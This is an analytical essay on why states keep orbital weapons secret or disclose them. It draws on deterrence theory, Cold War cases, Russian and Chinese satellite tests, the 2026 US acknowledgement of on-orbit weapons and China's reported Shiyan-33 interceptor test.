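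## Why would a state arm in orbit and say nothing, and when does it pay to speak?

Outsiders can track a satellite far more easily than they can determine its purpose, so a state that puts a weapon in orbit can usually choose how much to say about it. If the state does not publicly acknowledge the weapon or its purpose, the deployment is undeclared, even if rivals know about it. Silence can protect the weapon from countermeasures and the state from criticism. But a weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, so a state that wants to prevent an attack has a reason to reveal it.

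### Four kinds of silence

A state can keep quiet about a weapon in several ways, which differ in who knows what.

| Kind of silence | What rivals know | What the public knows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Nothing, or only that some larger satellite exists | The same | A jammer inside a satellite with another job |
| Disguised | That the object exists, but not what it is for | The same | A weapon that passes for a servicing satellite |
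| Unconfirmed | Enough to suspect a weapon | Enough to suspect a weapon | American missile defences as anti-satellite weapons before 2008 |
| Private | That the weapon exists | Nothing | American tracking of Soviet submarines, after spies gave it away |

It is hard to hide a satellite but easier to hide a weapon inside one. When experts tried to guess in 2021 what a secret American space weapon was, one suggestion was a jammer on certain military satellites that would switch on when another craft came too close, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Poised To Unveil, Demonstrate Classified Space Weapon*.

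Other states can see a disguised weapon in orbit but may not recognize it as a weapon. Its owner may not have to lie, since if the satellite also clears debris, the owner can truthfully say so.

The United States left one anti-satellite capability unconfirmed for years. In February 2008, a Navy ship used a modified missile defence interceptor to destroy a failing American spy satellite in Operation Burnt Frost. Critics complained that the operation had needlessly demonstrated an ability that was previously "known but implicit".

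The example of private knowledge is submarine tracking. In the 1960s the US Navy became very good at secretly tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American sailor, told the Soviet Union about the tracking, but the American public still didn't know. Moscow presumably kept quiet because publicity might have exposed the spies.

If rivals already know about a weapon, silence can no longer stop them from preparing for it. A government that still says nothing must have another motive, or no particular motive.

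### Reasons to keep quiet

The most obvious reason to keep an orbital weapon secret is to prevent countermeasures. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) distinguishes weapons that merely benefit from secrecy from those that depend on it, which it calls clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a cyberattack may stop working as soon as the enemy repairs the flaw it exploits. Secrecy is therefore most useful when the rival could fix its weakness before a war. A rival might be able to fix a flaw in a satellite's receiver that a jammer exploits, but it would find it harder to protect its satellites from a craft built to ram them. The satellites that support armed forces have little protection and can't manoeuvre much (Fiore, *Deterrent and Defensive Applications of Orbital Antisatellite Weapons*), so knowing about the weapon does little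 to protect them.

Silence can also delay a rival's deployment. Mahnken (2020) writes in *Selective Disclosure* that secret programmes "temporarily suspend interaction" between competitors. In the repeated game described earlier, a state that announces its weapon has the only one in orbit for one period before its rival responds. If the state says nothing, and the rival has a 20% chance per period of discovering the weapon, it has the only one for five periods on average. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, each extra period is worth 4 (T − P, or 5 − 1) before discounting.

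Aggressive and fearful states both have this incentive. In the assurance game, a state that arms only because it fears its rival gets 3 while it alone is armed and 2 once both are, so it too would prefer that the rival not find out. Silence is therefore poor evidence of hostile intent. A state gains nothing by staying silent if its rival has already decided to arm or assumes that the weapon exists.

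Some governments may stay silent because they worry more about voters and allies than about rivals. Breaking Defense describes the American public as largely wary of weapons in space, and Burnt Frost drew criticism both at home and from allied countries. In 2021, when the Pentagon had just issued its first policy on norms for space, one expert feared that unveiling a weapon would damage American efforts to set such norms for everyone. A state may also fear what it would lose by being seen to break a treaty or norm. These motives apply only if the audience would object to the weapon and does not already know about it. They can explain why a government stays silent about a weapon its rivals have discovered. The rivals could still expose the weapon, but they might have to reveal how they found out.

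Surprise is a separate military reason for silence. Fiore, a US Space Force major writing in 2023, points out that a satellite can't return to base or wait in a hangar until its owner needs it. Its path is predictable, so a known weapon is an easy target at the start of a war. Launching it during a crisis may take too long, and rivals would see the launch. A weapon that rivals mistake for something else is more likely to survive until its owner uses it. Surprise matters more to a state that expects to fight than to one that mainly wants to prevent a war.

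A state may also stay silent to hide weakness. The naval strategist Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because missiles and antennas crowded their upper decks, while American ships, which carried better missiles inside the hull, looked less impressive. Holmes thinks China gains in a similar way by displaying modern warships while leaving outsiders unsure how well they would fight. Hiding performance helps a weak state only if rivals, left to guess, overestimate it. Rivals could take silence as a sign of weakness if every state with a good weapon announced it, but some of the best weapons are the ones that most need secrecy.

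Finally, nobody may have chosen secrecy as a strategy. Mahnken notes that classification rules and other standard procedures sometimes settle the matter by default. In the United States, special access programmes restrict knowledge of the most sensitive weapons to a short list of people. Green and Long say that even the Defense Department's "super-users", who can see all of its programmes, may not be able to see those of the intelligence agencies. The few officials with a full picture are senior and very busy. In 2021 General DT Thompson, then second-in-command of the Space Force, said of declassification that he wished "we owned our own destiny in that regard". This kind of secrecy lasts until someone with the authority to end it has the time and the incentive, and a rival can't easily distinguish it from a deliberate plan.

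### When is it worth revealing a weapon?

A state that keeps a weapon secret can't use it to deter rivals, because they don't know to consider it when deciding whether to attack. If the state announces the weapon without proof, rivals may not believe it. If it proves the weapon works, they may learn enough to defeat it. Green and Long illustrate this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The machine works, but it doesn't deter an attack because the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about it.

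Secrecy can even make war more likely. Mahnken warns that rivals who don't know about American weapons may be too confident of winning. If both sides have secret weapons, both may be too confident.

Many scholars assumed that states would therefore always conceal such weapons and accept weaker deterrence. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue instead that states reveal some of them, depending on how unique the weapon is and how easily a rival could counter it. A state risks less by revealing a weapon if it has other ways to do the same job, or if a countermeasure would take years or might never work. A unique weapon that the rival could easily counter should stay secret, while a replaceable one that is hard to counter is the best candidate for disclosure. It is harder to say what a state should do with a weapon that is unique but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to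 counter.

A simple calculation shows how the two variables work together. Suppose a war would cost a state 100, and the chance of war is 10% if it keeps its weapon secret. Let w be how much the weapon would reduce the cost of the war, beyond what the state's other weapons could do, and let s be the share of that benefit that would remain after the rival learned about it. Let π be the chance of war after an announcement. The state expects to lose 0.1(100 − w) if it stays silent and π(100 − sw) if it speaks, so speaking is better when

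π < 0.1(100 − w)/(100 − sw)

The table shows how far an announcement would have to reduce the chance of war to be worthwhile.

| | Rival can counter the weapon completely (s = 0) | Rival can counter only a fifth of its value (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No good substitute (w = 30) | Below 7.0% | Below 9.2% |
| Good substitutes (w = 5) | Below 9.5% | Below 9.9% |

If a weapon is replaceable and hard to counter, even a slight deterrent effect justifies announcing it. Announcing a unique weapon that is easy to counter is justified only if doing so cuts the chance of war by almost a third. That is unlikely, because a rival that has fixed the weakness the weapon exploits has no more reason to fear it.

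The calculation leaves out what Green and Long consider the main benefit of disclosure, shaping a long competition in peacetime. Long explained this in International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In a major war, a state simply uses the weapon. In a crisis, revealing it may persuade the rival to back down, but unless the state secures a lasting political gain, the rival can fix its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. In peacetime, a well-chosen disclosure may persuade the rival to give up part of the competition.

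### The Cold War cases

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, US officials believed that tracking the submarines gave them unique warning of a major war, and that the Soviet Union could easily make them harder to find. For both reasons, the United States kept its tracking secret until the Walker spy ring revealed it. The Soviet Union then built much longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay near home, protected by other forces. The United States needed years to recover some of the advantage it had lost.

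By the 1980s, American officials were confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if it knew how the Navy found them. Senior admirals began to discuss submarine detection more openly, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that American military and industrial power was too great to overcome.

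The change fits the theory, since the Americans became more open when they thought the Soviet Union was less able to respond. But they had not been completely silent before. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets. The two accounts are compatible if the United States was fairly open about its aim but hid how well it could achieve it. The effects of the leak are uncertain. Holmes attributes the Soviet retreat to home waters partly to improving American technology and partly to a long-standing Soviet preference for defence, which longer-range missiles made easier to act on.

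Green and Long's 2017 article adds three shorter cases from the 1980s.

| Case | What the United States did | Why, according to Green and Long |
|---|---|---|
| CANOPY WING, a programme to disrupt Soviet military command | Concealed it | It was potentially decisive in a war, and the Soviet Union could fix the weaknesses fairly easily |
| Intercepted Soviet radio messages about the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 | Revealed them to show that Moscow was lying | The ability was not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces would resist an expensive overhaul |
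| Stealth aircraft | Revealed that they worked, while spreading false information about how | Deception could preserve both the deterrent and the military advantage for a time |

The account of CANOPY WING comes from East German intelligence, and the details of the stealth deception come partly from a man who helped run it. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for defeating stealth. That is consistent with a successful deception, but the Soviets may simply have found stealth difficult to defeat.

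The historical record is uneven because most states conceal or exaggerate their military power, according to a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024). This is partly why the study uses a formal model of crisis bargaining. Historians know about secrets that states revealed, spies stole or archives later released. Weapons that stayed secret are missing from the record, so the known cases probably make disclosure look more common than it is.

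Long acknowledged in the interview that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to account for a state's ability to keep its secrets. This matters because a state may overestimate how much it would lose by revealing a weapon. If spies have already stolen the secret, the rival may be working on a countermeasure while the public and allies know nothing.

Another difficulty is that a rival may copy a weapon instead of countering it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the danger of technology spreading in an exchange with Green and Long, published as *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). Uniqueness, in Green and Long's sense, concerns whether the owner has a substitute, so it does not measure how easily someone else could build the same thing. Fiore similarly argues that the inventor of an orbital weapon has a reason to hide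 it if a rival could copy it and use it against the inventor.

Green and Long could answer that the danger of copying is small if rivals would soon develop the weapon anyway, and Long said in International Security that the two variables were never meant to be exhaustive. Copying still deserves separate attention in space because some states depend on satellites more than others. If the United States demonstrated a cheap way to disable satellites, a rival with fewer of them could gain more from the idea than the United States did.

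### A jammer, an inspector and a constellation of interceptors

A state has strong reason to hide its particular jamming methods, but little reason to hide that it can jam at all. According to Defense Daily's *CSIS Suggests Deterrence Value of Disclosing More U.S. Counterspace Systems*, the US Space Force announced in 2024 that it had tested the Remote Modular Terminal, a ground-based jammer. Revealing that a similar device was in orbit might do little harm if jammers on the ground could do the same job. But a rival that learned which signals the device attacked, and how, might protect itself by changing frequencies or software. So the owner could admit that the jammer existed and hide how it worked. Complete secrecy would make more sense if the jammer were the only way to silence an important satellite and a software update could defeat it.

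A satellite that manoeuvres close to others to inspect them is harder to hide, and disclosure reduces its usefulness less. In 2014 General William Shelton, the head of Air Force Space Command, casually revealed such a programme, GSSAP, during a presentation. Its satellites inspect objects in and near geostationary orbit. Trackers would probably have noticed the close approaches anyway, and an operator who knows a satellite is being inspected can do little except move it away.

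If an inspection satellite could also attack, both of Green and Long's variables might still favour disclosing the weapon, provided the owner had several such satellites and rivals needed years to build bodyguard satellites. Yet the owner might admit to the inspections and stay silent about the weapon, because otherwise every approach would look like a threat. Neither variable covers that political harm, so a state could have good reasons for silence even where Green and Long's theory favours disclosure.

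Nobody could hide thousands of interceptors, and a shield discourages an attack only if the attacker knows about it. Secrecy would help only with details, such as which decoys would fool the sensors. The owner might also leave the interceptors' ability to hit satellites unconfirmed, as the United States did with its missile defences before Operation Burnt Frost in 2008. Rivals would probably assume the interceptors had that ability anyway. China and Russia had long alleged that American missile defences were also anti-satellite weapons, and critics said Burnt Frost confirmed it.

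### The American argument over disclosure

General John Hyten, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2021, was the best-known American advocate of revealing more. "Deterrence does not happen in the black; deterrence happens in the white," he said in January 2021, using "black" for secret programmes and "white" for public ones. He and other commanders also argued that the United States needed offensive space weapons as part of its deterrent.

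In August 2021 Breaking Defense reported that Hyten was leading an effort to declassify a secret space weapon and demonstrate it in public. Its sources expected the demonstration to show how the United States could damage or destroy a satellite. Officials in the Trump administration had apparently planned to announce the weapon at a space conference in 2020, but the organisers cancelled it because of the pandemic. The Biden administration then reconsidered the plan. Some people expected an announcement at the 2021 conference, until the crisis in Afghanistan intervened. The Director of National Intelligence had to agree to the declassification, and President Biden had to approve it.

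The report relied on anonymous sources, who did not identify the weapon. Outside experts suggested a mobile ground-based laser, jammers on military satellites, or bodyguard satellites armed with high-powered microwaves. These would call for different decisions about disclosure, because rivals can do more to counter some kinds of jamming than a microwave weapon that burns out their electronics.

Matthew Donovan, a former under secretary of the Air Force, agreed with Hyten that weapons held back as an "ace in the hole" do not deter, but thought the United States should keep some of them for an actual war. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, had described a similar policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Neither statement identifies which weapons to reveal and which to conceal.

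Critics thought the Pentagon was asking the question too late. A former defence official told Breaking Defense that a state should design a weapon from the start so that it can reveal it without ruining it or causing escalation. Another former official objected that Burnt Frost showed China that the United States could also shoot down satellites, but did nothing to stop China from shooting down American ones. This objection is serious because the United States would probably lose the most from such an exchange.

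Hyten also drew too sharp a contrast between black and white. A weapon can deter an attack only if the rival knows about it, but the public doesn't have to know. The Soviet Union rebuilt its submarine force in response to an American capability that most Americans had never heard of. A government could presumably tell a rival in private, or let the rival's spies find the evidence, although the rival might suspect a bluff.

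Whitman Cobb (2025), in *Costly Signals in Space*, gives a reason why a public announcement might be more convincing. It can be a costly signal, an action that shows a state is serious because a bluffing state would find it unattractive. Declassifying a weapon takes bureaucratic effort, makes operations harder and exposes the weapon to countermeasures, so a state that does it anyway shows resolve. A better-informed public can also punish leaders who back down from a threat, a penalty political scientists call audience costs.

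The argument about countermeasures has a weakness, because a state that falsely claims to have a weapon gives its rivals nothing to counter and so loses less by announcing than a state with a real weapon does. Among states with real weapons, one that intends to use its weapon loses more by exposing it than one that never would. Announcing therefore does the most harm to states that mean what they say, when a costly signal should be hardest on bluffers. A demonstration would at least prove that the weapon exists. Audience costs are more promising, but they depend on a public that follows military space policy closely enough to notice a broken promise.

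### Some weapons on display and others in reserve

Fiore tries to avoid the trade-off by using different weapons for deterrence and defence. The United States would openly field many small, cheap anti-satellite weapons in orbit to threaten the satellites an enemy's armed forces rely on. The enemy could do little to protect those satellites, so publicity would not make the weapons much less effective. So many weapons would be hard to destroy in a first strike, and losses would be fairly cheap to replace. Crews could practise with the weapons and train with allies. In peacetime, the weapons could escort a suspicious satellite away from an American one, much as fighter aircraft escort intruders out of a country's airspace.

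A small number of expensive, specialised weapons would remain secret, to be used against an enemy's orbital weapons if deterrence failed. Fiore suggests that they could be disguised as harmless satellites in peacetime, which is practical only for a small force. He admits that, because of the secrecy, fewer people would know how to operate the weapons, allies could not easily train with them, and smaller companies without security clearances could not contribute. Holmes similarly argues that secret weapons in general, even good ones, may perform poorly if their crews have never practised under realistic conditions.

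This division makes sense for deterrence. It follows Green and Long's logic, since the cheap weapons would be replaceable and hard to counter, while the specialised ones would be neither. Fiore also suggests revealing some secret weapons as war approaches, to complicate the enemy's plans. Long is more sceptical of disclosures in a crisis because the rival can then prepare for the next crisis, although preparing may take longer when the hardware is already in orbit.

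Fiore's answer to the danger of an arms race is less persuasive. He suggests that the United States could slow the race by displaying weapons that match or are slightly worse than its rivals', while keeping its best ones secret. But he makes this proposal in a public journal that rivals can read. A rival that took it seriously would assume that the United States was displaying only part of its force, and would prepare for more.

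Disguised weapons would also make it harder for anyone to show restraint. Suppose a rival in the assurance game is 80% sure that the United States is hiding no weapons among its harmless-looking satellites. The rival then learns that disguise is official policy, and its confidence falls to 60%. That is below the two-thirds it needs to hold back, so it deploys. The United States may have hidden only a few weapons, but the rival would have reason to suspect many more satellites.

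### Admitting that a weapon exists and little more

Partial disclosure is a compromise in which a state admits that it has a weapon but withholds the details. CSIS's 2025 assessment of space threats suggested that the United States consider revealing more, though not all, of its counterspace weapons, as France and Germany were already doing. The American acknowledgement of September 2026 (AP, 2026) was a disclosure of this kind.

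Holmes supports revealing what a weapon can do without revealing how it works. A navy could convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance without publishing the technical data on its missiles and sensors. Similarly, a state might say that it can temporarily disable a satellite without saying which frequencies it would jam. The rival would then know roughly what it is risking but not how to prevent the attack.

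If the description is too vague, however, the rival has to guess. Suppose it thinks the owner is equally likely to have 2, 10 or 60 weapons in orbit. The average is 24, but a cautious planner might prepare for 60. If the owner has only two, the rival is preparing for a force 30 times as large as the real one. Publishing the number would help only if the rival believed it, and the rival can't check the number if it can't tell which objects in orbit are weapons. The owner could still rule out the worst possibilities in ways that rivals can check. For example, it could limit how many of its satellites manoeuvre near others, whatever their purpose.

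Mahnken suggests that a state could benefit from a rival's wrong guesses by revealing part of a capability, or even hinting at one that doesn't exist, so that the rival wastes money on countermeasures. He would also consider whether the rival's military bureaucracy is likely to overreact, how fast and at what cost the rival could respond, and how soon the first state could make its next move. Real cases suggest this can work. In War on the Rocks, he recalls that American investment in bombers during the Cold War took advantage of the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence.

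Soviet air defences were expensive and stayed mostly on Soviet territory. But a rival that overestimates the number of American weapons in orbit might respond with more weapons of its own, and these could attack American satellites even though the estimate was wrong.

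## What have states put in orbit without announcing it, and how did it become known?

Since 1968, states have tested weapons in orbit while describing the tests as something harmless. Rival governments often noticed quickly because their radars recorded something odd, but the public sometimes waited years for an explanation. Only the United States has announced that it now has weapons in orbit, and it has said very little about them.

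### Soviet interceptors and an armed space station

The Soviet Union began testing interceptors in orbit in the late 1960s, as West recalls in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (2026). In October and November 1968, the satellites Kosmos 249 and Kosmos 252 each closed in on Kosmos 248 and exploded nearby. The interceptors entered an orbit that took them close to the target, homed in with their own radar and exploded, spraying it with fragments. The Soviet Union tested about 20 of them up to 1982. It kept them on the ground between tests, so nobody could have found one waiting in orbit.

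The Soviet government used the name Kosmos for both military and scientific satellites, and announced them all with a stock phrase about research in outer space. But American radars could follow each approach and count the debris afterwards. In 1977 Harold Brown, the US Defense Secretary, said publicly that the anti-satellite system was operational, but Moscow still did not admit it. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, although it had started testing them there 15 years earlier. The tracking data, the debris and later Russian accounts all agree, so there is no serious doubt about this case.

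The gun on the Salyut-3 space station stayed secret for much longer. The Soviet Union launched the station in June 1974 and presented it as another civilian research station, but it was a military reconnaissance post armed with an automatic cannon, apparently to fend off American spacecraft. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, identify the cannon as a 23-millimetre gun designed for aircraft, and the only gun known to have been fired in space. Controllers fired it in January 1975, after the crew had gone home and shortly before the station burned up in the atmosphere.

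Western observers suspected that Salyut-3 had a military purpose, because its orbit was low and its crew were officers. There is no sign that they knew about the cannon, which became public only after the Soviet Union dissolved and Russians began to write about the programme. The cannon certainly existed, though accounts of the firing differ in detail. A planned successor would have fired a small missile, but Trevithick and Altman know of no evidence that it reached orbit.

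### Fast objects from Russian satellites

Russia launched Kosmos 2519 in June 2017. That August its defence ministry announced that a smaller satellite had separated from it to inspect other Russian spacecraft. On 30 October the smaller satellite released a third object, Kosmos 2523, at about 27 metres per second. An inspection satellite would normally separate much more slowly. An American official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in August 2018 that the behaviour did not fit an inspection mission, and Russia rejected the accusation.

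A similar sequence followed two years later. Russia launched Kosmos 2542 in November 2019, and the satellite soon released another, Kosmos 2543, which Russia also described as an inspector. The two then manoeuvred near an American spy satellite, and the head of the US Space Force complained publicly. On 15 July 2020 Kosmos 2543 released an object near another Russian satellite, at well over 100 metres per second by outside estimates. Eight days later US Space Command called this a test of an anti-satellite weapon. Russia said the satellite had been carrying out an inspection and had endangered nobody.

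The speeds are fairly certain, because anyone with good radar data can compare the two orbits and trace them back to the moment of separation. The purpose of the releases has to be inferred. A projectile is the most natural explanation for the 2020 release, because an inspector satellite would not need to separate at such high speed. But the object hit nothing, and Russia could have released it as a target for tracking practice.

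In October 2026 a Russian military satellite approached one belonging to ICEYE, a company that takes radar images from orbit. Analysts thought it could have been rehearsing an attack, according to *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An approach is weaker evidence of a weapon than a fast release. ICEYE has supplied Ukraine with intelligence on Russia (Cook, *How China's space weapons could threaten America*, 2026), which gave Russia an obvious reason to take an interest, though it is unclear whether this satellite did that work. Russia's defence ministry did not comment.

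### Chinese satellites and a spaceplane

China's satellites are harder to classify, because there was no public evidence that any had fired anything before October 2026, and some have done useful work, such as Shijian-21, which towed away a dead satellite. The five spacecraft that American officials said were "dogfighting" may only have been practising close manoeuvres. China also has a reusable spaceplane, which first flew in September 2020. State media announce its flights and say that it tests technology for the peaceful use of space, but do not say what it carries.

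On a flight that began in August 2022, China's spaceplane released an object and then repeatedly returned to it. LeoLabs, an American company with its own tracking radars, found signs that the spaceplane had docked with the object or captured it at least twice. LeoLabs tracked another release in June 2026. These movements show that China can release an object in orbit and probably retrieve it, but they don't show what the object was for.

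The United States has been secretive about its spaceplane, the X-37B. On a flight that ended in October 2019, the X-37B released small satellites that the United States did not list in its public catalogue until after the spaceplane had landed. Few American commentators would accept that as evidence of a weapon, and the Chinese releases are no better evidence.

China may also have jammers in orbit, which radar could not identify as weapons. According to Cook, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in October 2026 that the Chinese military has jamming systems in space. A jammer looks like any other satellite until it transmits, and even then only the operator of the affected satellite may notice. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the claim of an agency that works for a rival of China, although the Secure World Foundation also thinks that China and Russia probably have such jammers.

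### What the United States admitted

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, told a conference near Washington that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons", which he said could defend American forces against hostile action. When his host asked for more detail, Meink said that the "phrase was very well thought out" and that he would say the same thing again, as Smith reports in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (2026). The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said its members were operating such weapons, so they were not just experiments.

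American officials had previously talked about space systems with the potential for counterspace use. The Secure World Foundation thinks the word "weapons" was the most notable part of the announcement. Its chief director for space security, Victoria Samson, told Smith that no government official had ever acknowledged putting "an actually designed weapon" in space. The technology dates back to at least 1986, when a US experiment called Delta 180 tested an interception between two spacecraft in orbit.

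Officials have withheld almost everything else. According to West, they have not disclosed the type or number of weapons, when and where the United States deployed them, their effects, whether they are dedicated weapons or satellites with another purpose, or whether anyone has tested them.

Officials said little about the weapons, but they did use the term "space control", which in Space Force doctrine covers attack as well as defence. The term does not cover support from space for other military operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), so the weapons are probably meant for use against satellites and not against targets on the ground. They are probably not Golden Dome interceptors either, because Meink mentioned those separately in the same speech, saying that they had reached the stage of "flight-ready hardware".

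Schiess said that the weapons can defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks", which presumably means attacks on Earth by an enemy that uses satellites to find its targets. A weapon in orbit could stop such an attack only by interfering with those satellites. The Arms Control Association infers that the Pentagon might use the weapons to disable other countries' satellites that are supporting military operations, as well as to protect American ones.

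Two days after Meink's speech, CNN reported that Russia had given Iran satellite intelligence before an Iranian missile strike on a US base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March. The strike wounded 12 Americans and destroyed a radar aircraft. If the United States had jammed a Russian satellite to prevent the strike, the jamming would have fitted Schiess's description, but Russia would surely have called it an attack.

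Most outside analysts who have offered a guess suspect jammers. The Secure World Foundation reasons that the Space Force has had a policy of avoiding debris for several years, which makes a weapon that smashes satellites unlikely. Samson and the astronomer Jonathan McDowell both think a jammer is plausible. But Cook reports that a military spokesperson said the American weapons included "kinetic and non-kinetic" ones, and kinetic weapons strike their target. That would be a major disclosure if the spokesperson was describing what is in orbit. However, Space Force doctrine defines space control in almost the same words, so the spokesperson may only have been explaining the term, and a jammer remains the better guess.

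Nobody outside the government has matched the announcement to a particular satellite, so the evidence that the weapons exist is the government's own statements. A bluff seems unlikely, since two senior officials made the claim on successive days and the Pentagon repeated it in December.

### Why speak in September?

The official reason for the announcement is deterrence, and Meink later linked the two. West thinks the timing and venue were deliberate. In December a Pentagon official said that the department had been "transparent" about the weapons at the president's direction. "Transparent" overstates what was disclosed in one carefully worded sentence, but the official's remark suggests that the president made the decision to announce.

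Deterrence is only part of a convincing explanation, because rivals were probably not surprised that the weapons existed. Samson already assumed that the United States had jammers in orbit, and Chinese and Russian planners had every reason to assume the same. They did learn that Washington would call such things weapons and might use them against satellites that help an enemy on the ground. The prospect of such use could deter rivals, and would make most sense as a warning to Russia not to help Iran again, though no official has said so.

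Samson and her colleague at the Secure World Foundation, Almudena Azcárate Ortega, suggest another motive, that the Space Force wanted to establish itself as a branch that fights as well as supporting the others. The setting fits, since the audience at the Air & Space Forces Association conference was full of officers and contractors. US Space Command had also held its first live exercise in manoeuvring satellites in the first week of September, while six allies ran a parallel one. Both motives could be real, and either would have been a reason to keep the statement short and leave out details.

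CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) reported that China and Russia responded, and that China warned against making space a battlefield. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, urged the United States to "stop expanding military build-up in outer space", according to *Hype of alleged Chinese space weapon test* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Guo did not say whether China also had weapons in space.

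Samson had expected something like this. She told Smith that China and Russia would either cite the announcement as further proof that the United States was the bad actor in orbit or use it to justify their own weapons. She thought either would end badly for the United States.

### Shiyan-33 and the October test

China launched the Shiyan-33 satellite on 27 March 2026. Chinese state media described its mission as scientific experiments on the space environment. It is about the size of a large car, and the American public catalogue listed it like any other satellite.

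On 1 December Reuters reported that China had tested a weapon in low Earth orbit in late October. It cited four unnamed people, one of whom described part of a system that could hit a satellite with a missile or other projectile. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) gave a similar account from two unnamed sources, who may have been among Reuters' four.

Three days later, Reuters reported a more surprising version, which The Straits Times ran as *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Three unnamed people said China had launched a missile from Earth and that Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile at it in flight. They also said US officials had identified the satellite as a weapon. If they are right, this was the first publicly known attempt to shoot down a missile from orbit.

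The Pentagon confirmed much less. On 1 December an official said that it was "aware of China's recent space weapon test" and described the test as evidence that China was developing weapons that threaten American security. The official did not name the satellite or mention an interception, and the Pentagon declined to comment when Reuters asked about those details for its second report. President Trump said that the United States was looking at the test and added, "We test weapons in space," without saying which weapons he meant.

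On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said on the record that China had used a weapon from space for the first time ever. He said he was surprised by the "brazenness" of the act but not by the capability. AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026) took his remarks as a warning of a new military challenge. Paparo also described what he had seen as a "space-based payload for integrated air and missile defense", and said that China had tried to mask it with a launch from the ground. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander*, treats these remarks as official confirmation that Shiyan-33 fired the interceptor. The remarks come close to confirming this, but Paparo does not name the satellite in the passages that Altman quotes.

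His remark about masking also leaves the missile's role unclear. Altman points out that it could have been the target, or a distraction to hide what was happening in orbit. It could also have been both, because a missile test gives a country something to shoot at, a reason to warn aircraft away, and a plausible explanation for anything foreign sensors pick up.

| Claim | Who supports it | How sure |
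|---|---|---|
| China tested a space weapon in October | The Pentagon; unnamed sources | Very likely |
| China used the weapon from orbit, and it was for missile defence | Paparo; unnamed sources | Very likely |
| Shiyan-33 fired it | Unnamed sources; tracking data are consistent | Likely |
| The projectile was aimed at a missile from Earth | Unnamed sources; Paparo's account leaves room for doubt | Likely |
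| The projectile hit the missile | Nobody | Unknown |
| The weapon could hit satellites too | Unnamed sources | Plausible, but no public test |

Independent data fit the story but don't prove it. LeoLabs recorded small changes in Shiyan-33's altitude around the time of the test. According to *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026), observers also found that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile test from the Taiyuan launch site on 31 October. A satellite in low orbit is within range of any one site for only a few minutes at a time, so a close match would be unlikely by chance. But nobody has confirmed that the Taiyuan launch was connected to the test, and Reuters could not find out where the missile its sources described was launched.

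Satellites belonging to Vantor, an American imaging company, photographed Shiyan-33 from about 50 kilometres away on 23 August and 10 November, before and after the test. The pictures show solar panels ten metres across, thrusters that can swivel, which would help a satellite to aim, and what seems to be an adapter ring, the usual fitting that joins a satellite to its rocket. Trevithick finds no clear sign of a launcher, but adds that one might not be obvious, because an interceptor that works in a vacuum can look like a tiny spacecraft. Vantor therefore had good pictures of the satellite two months before it reportedly fired at a missile, but nobody could have worked out from them what the satellite was.

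The lack of debris is only weak evidence that the projectile missed. One of ABC's sources thought an explosive strike unlikely because public tracking data showed no new fragments in low orbit. But if the projectile dived out of orbit to meet the missile, most of the pieces would have fallen back to Earth very quickly. A hit at a higher altitude would probably have left fragments that radars could detect for at least a few days. Two of Reuters' sources said the attempt probably gave China useful data whether or not it hit.

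Chinese officials have neither confirmed nor denied the test. On 1 December the embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the test and declined to say whether China has weapons in space. Global Times objected that all the information came from anonymous sources. It quoted a military commentator, Song Zhongping, who said Washington exaggerates Chinese threats to justify its own weapons, and that China tests technology in orbit mainly for missions to the Moon and Mars.

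On 8 December a reporter asked China's defence ministry whether it could confirm the test and whether China had been responding to the American announcement. Xinhua's *国防部：反对任何无端渲染所谓“中国太空威胁”的行为* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Jiang Bin, answered neither question. He could easily have denied the test if there had been none, but instead he said that China opposed groundless talk of a "Chinese space threat" and had always opposed weapons in space.

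Song's objection has some merit, because the story was convenient for supporters of Golden Dome, whose budget a Senate committee had just proposed to cut. The unnamed sources may have wanted to help the programme, which would be a good reason to doubt details such as how close the projectile came. But an admiral has since made the main claim on the record, the tracking data are consistent with it, and Beijing has not denied it despite having two chances to do so.

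China would also need much more than one test to build a missile shield. Samson told Reuters that it would face the same problem as Golden Dome and would need "thousands and thousands of interceptors" to cover any place on Earth. A few interceptors would be more useful against satellites. Two of Reuters' sources said American officials see the weapon as a threat to U.S. satellites, and one of the sources called it a "system of many targets".

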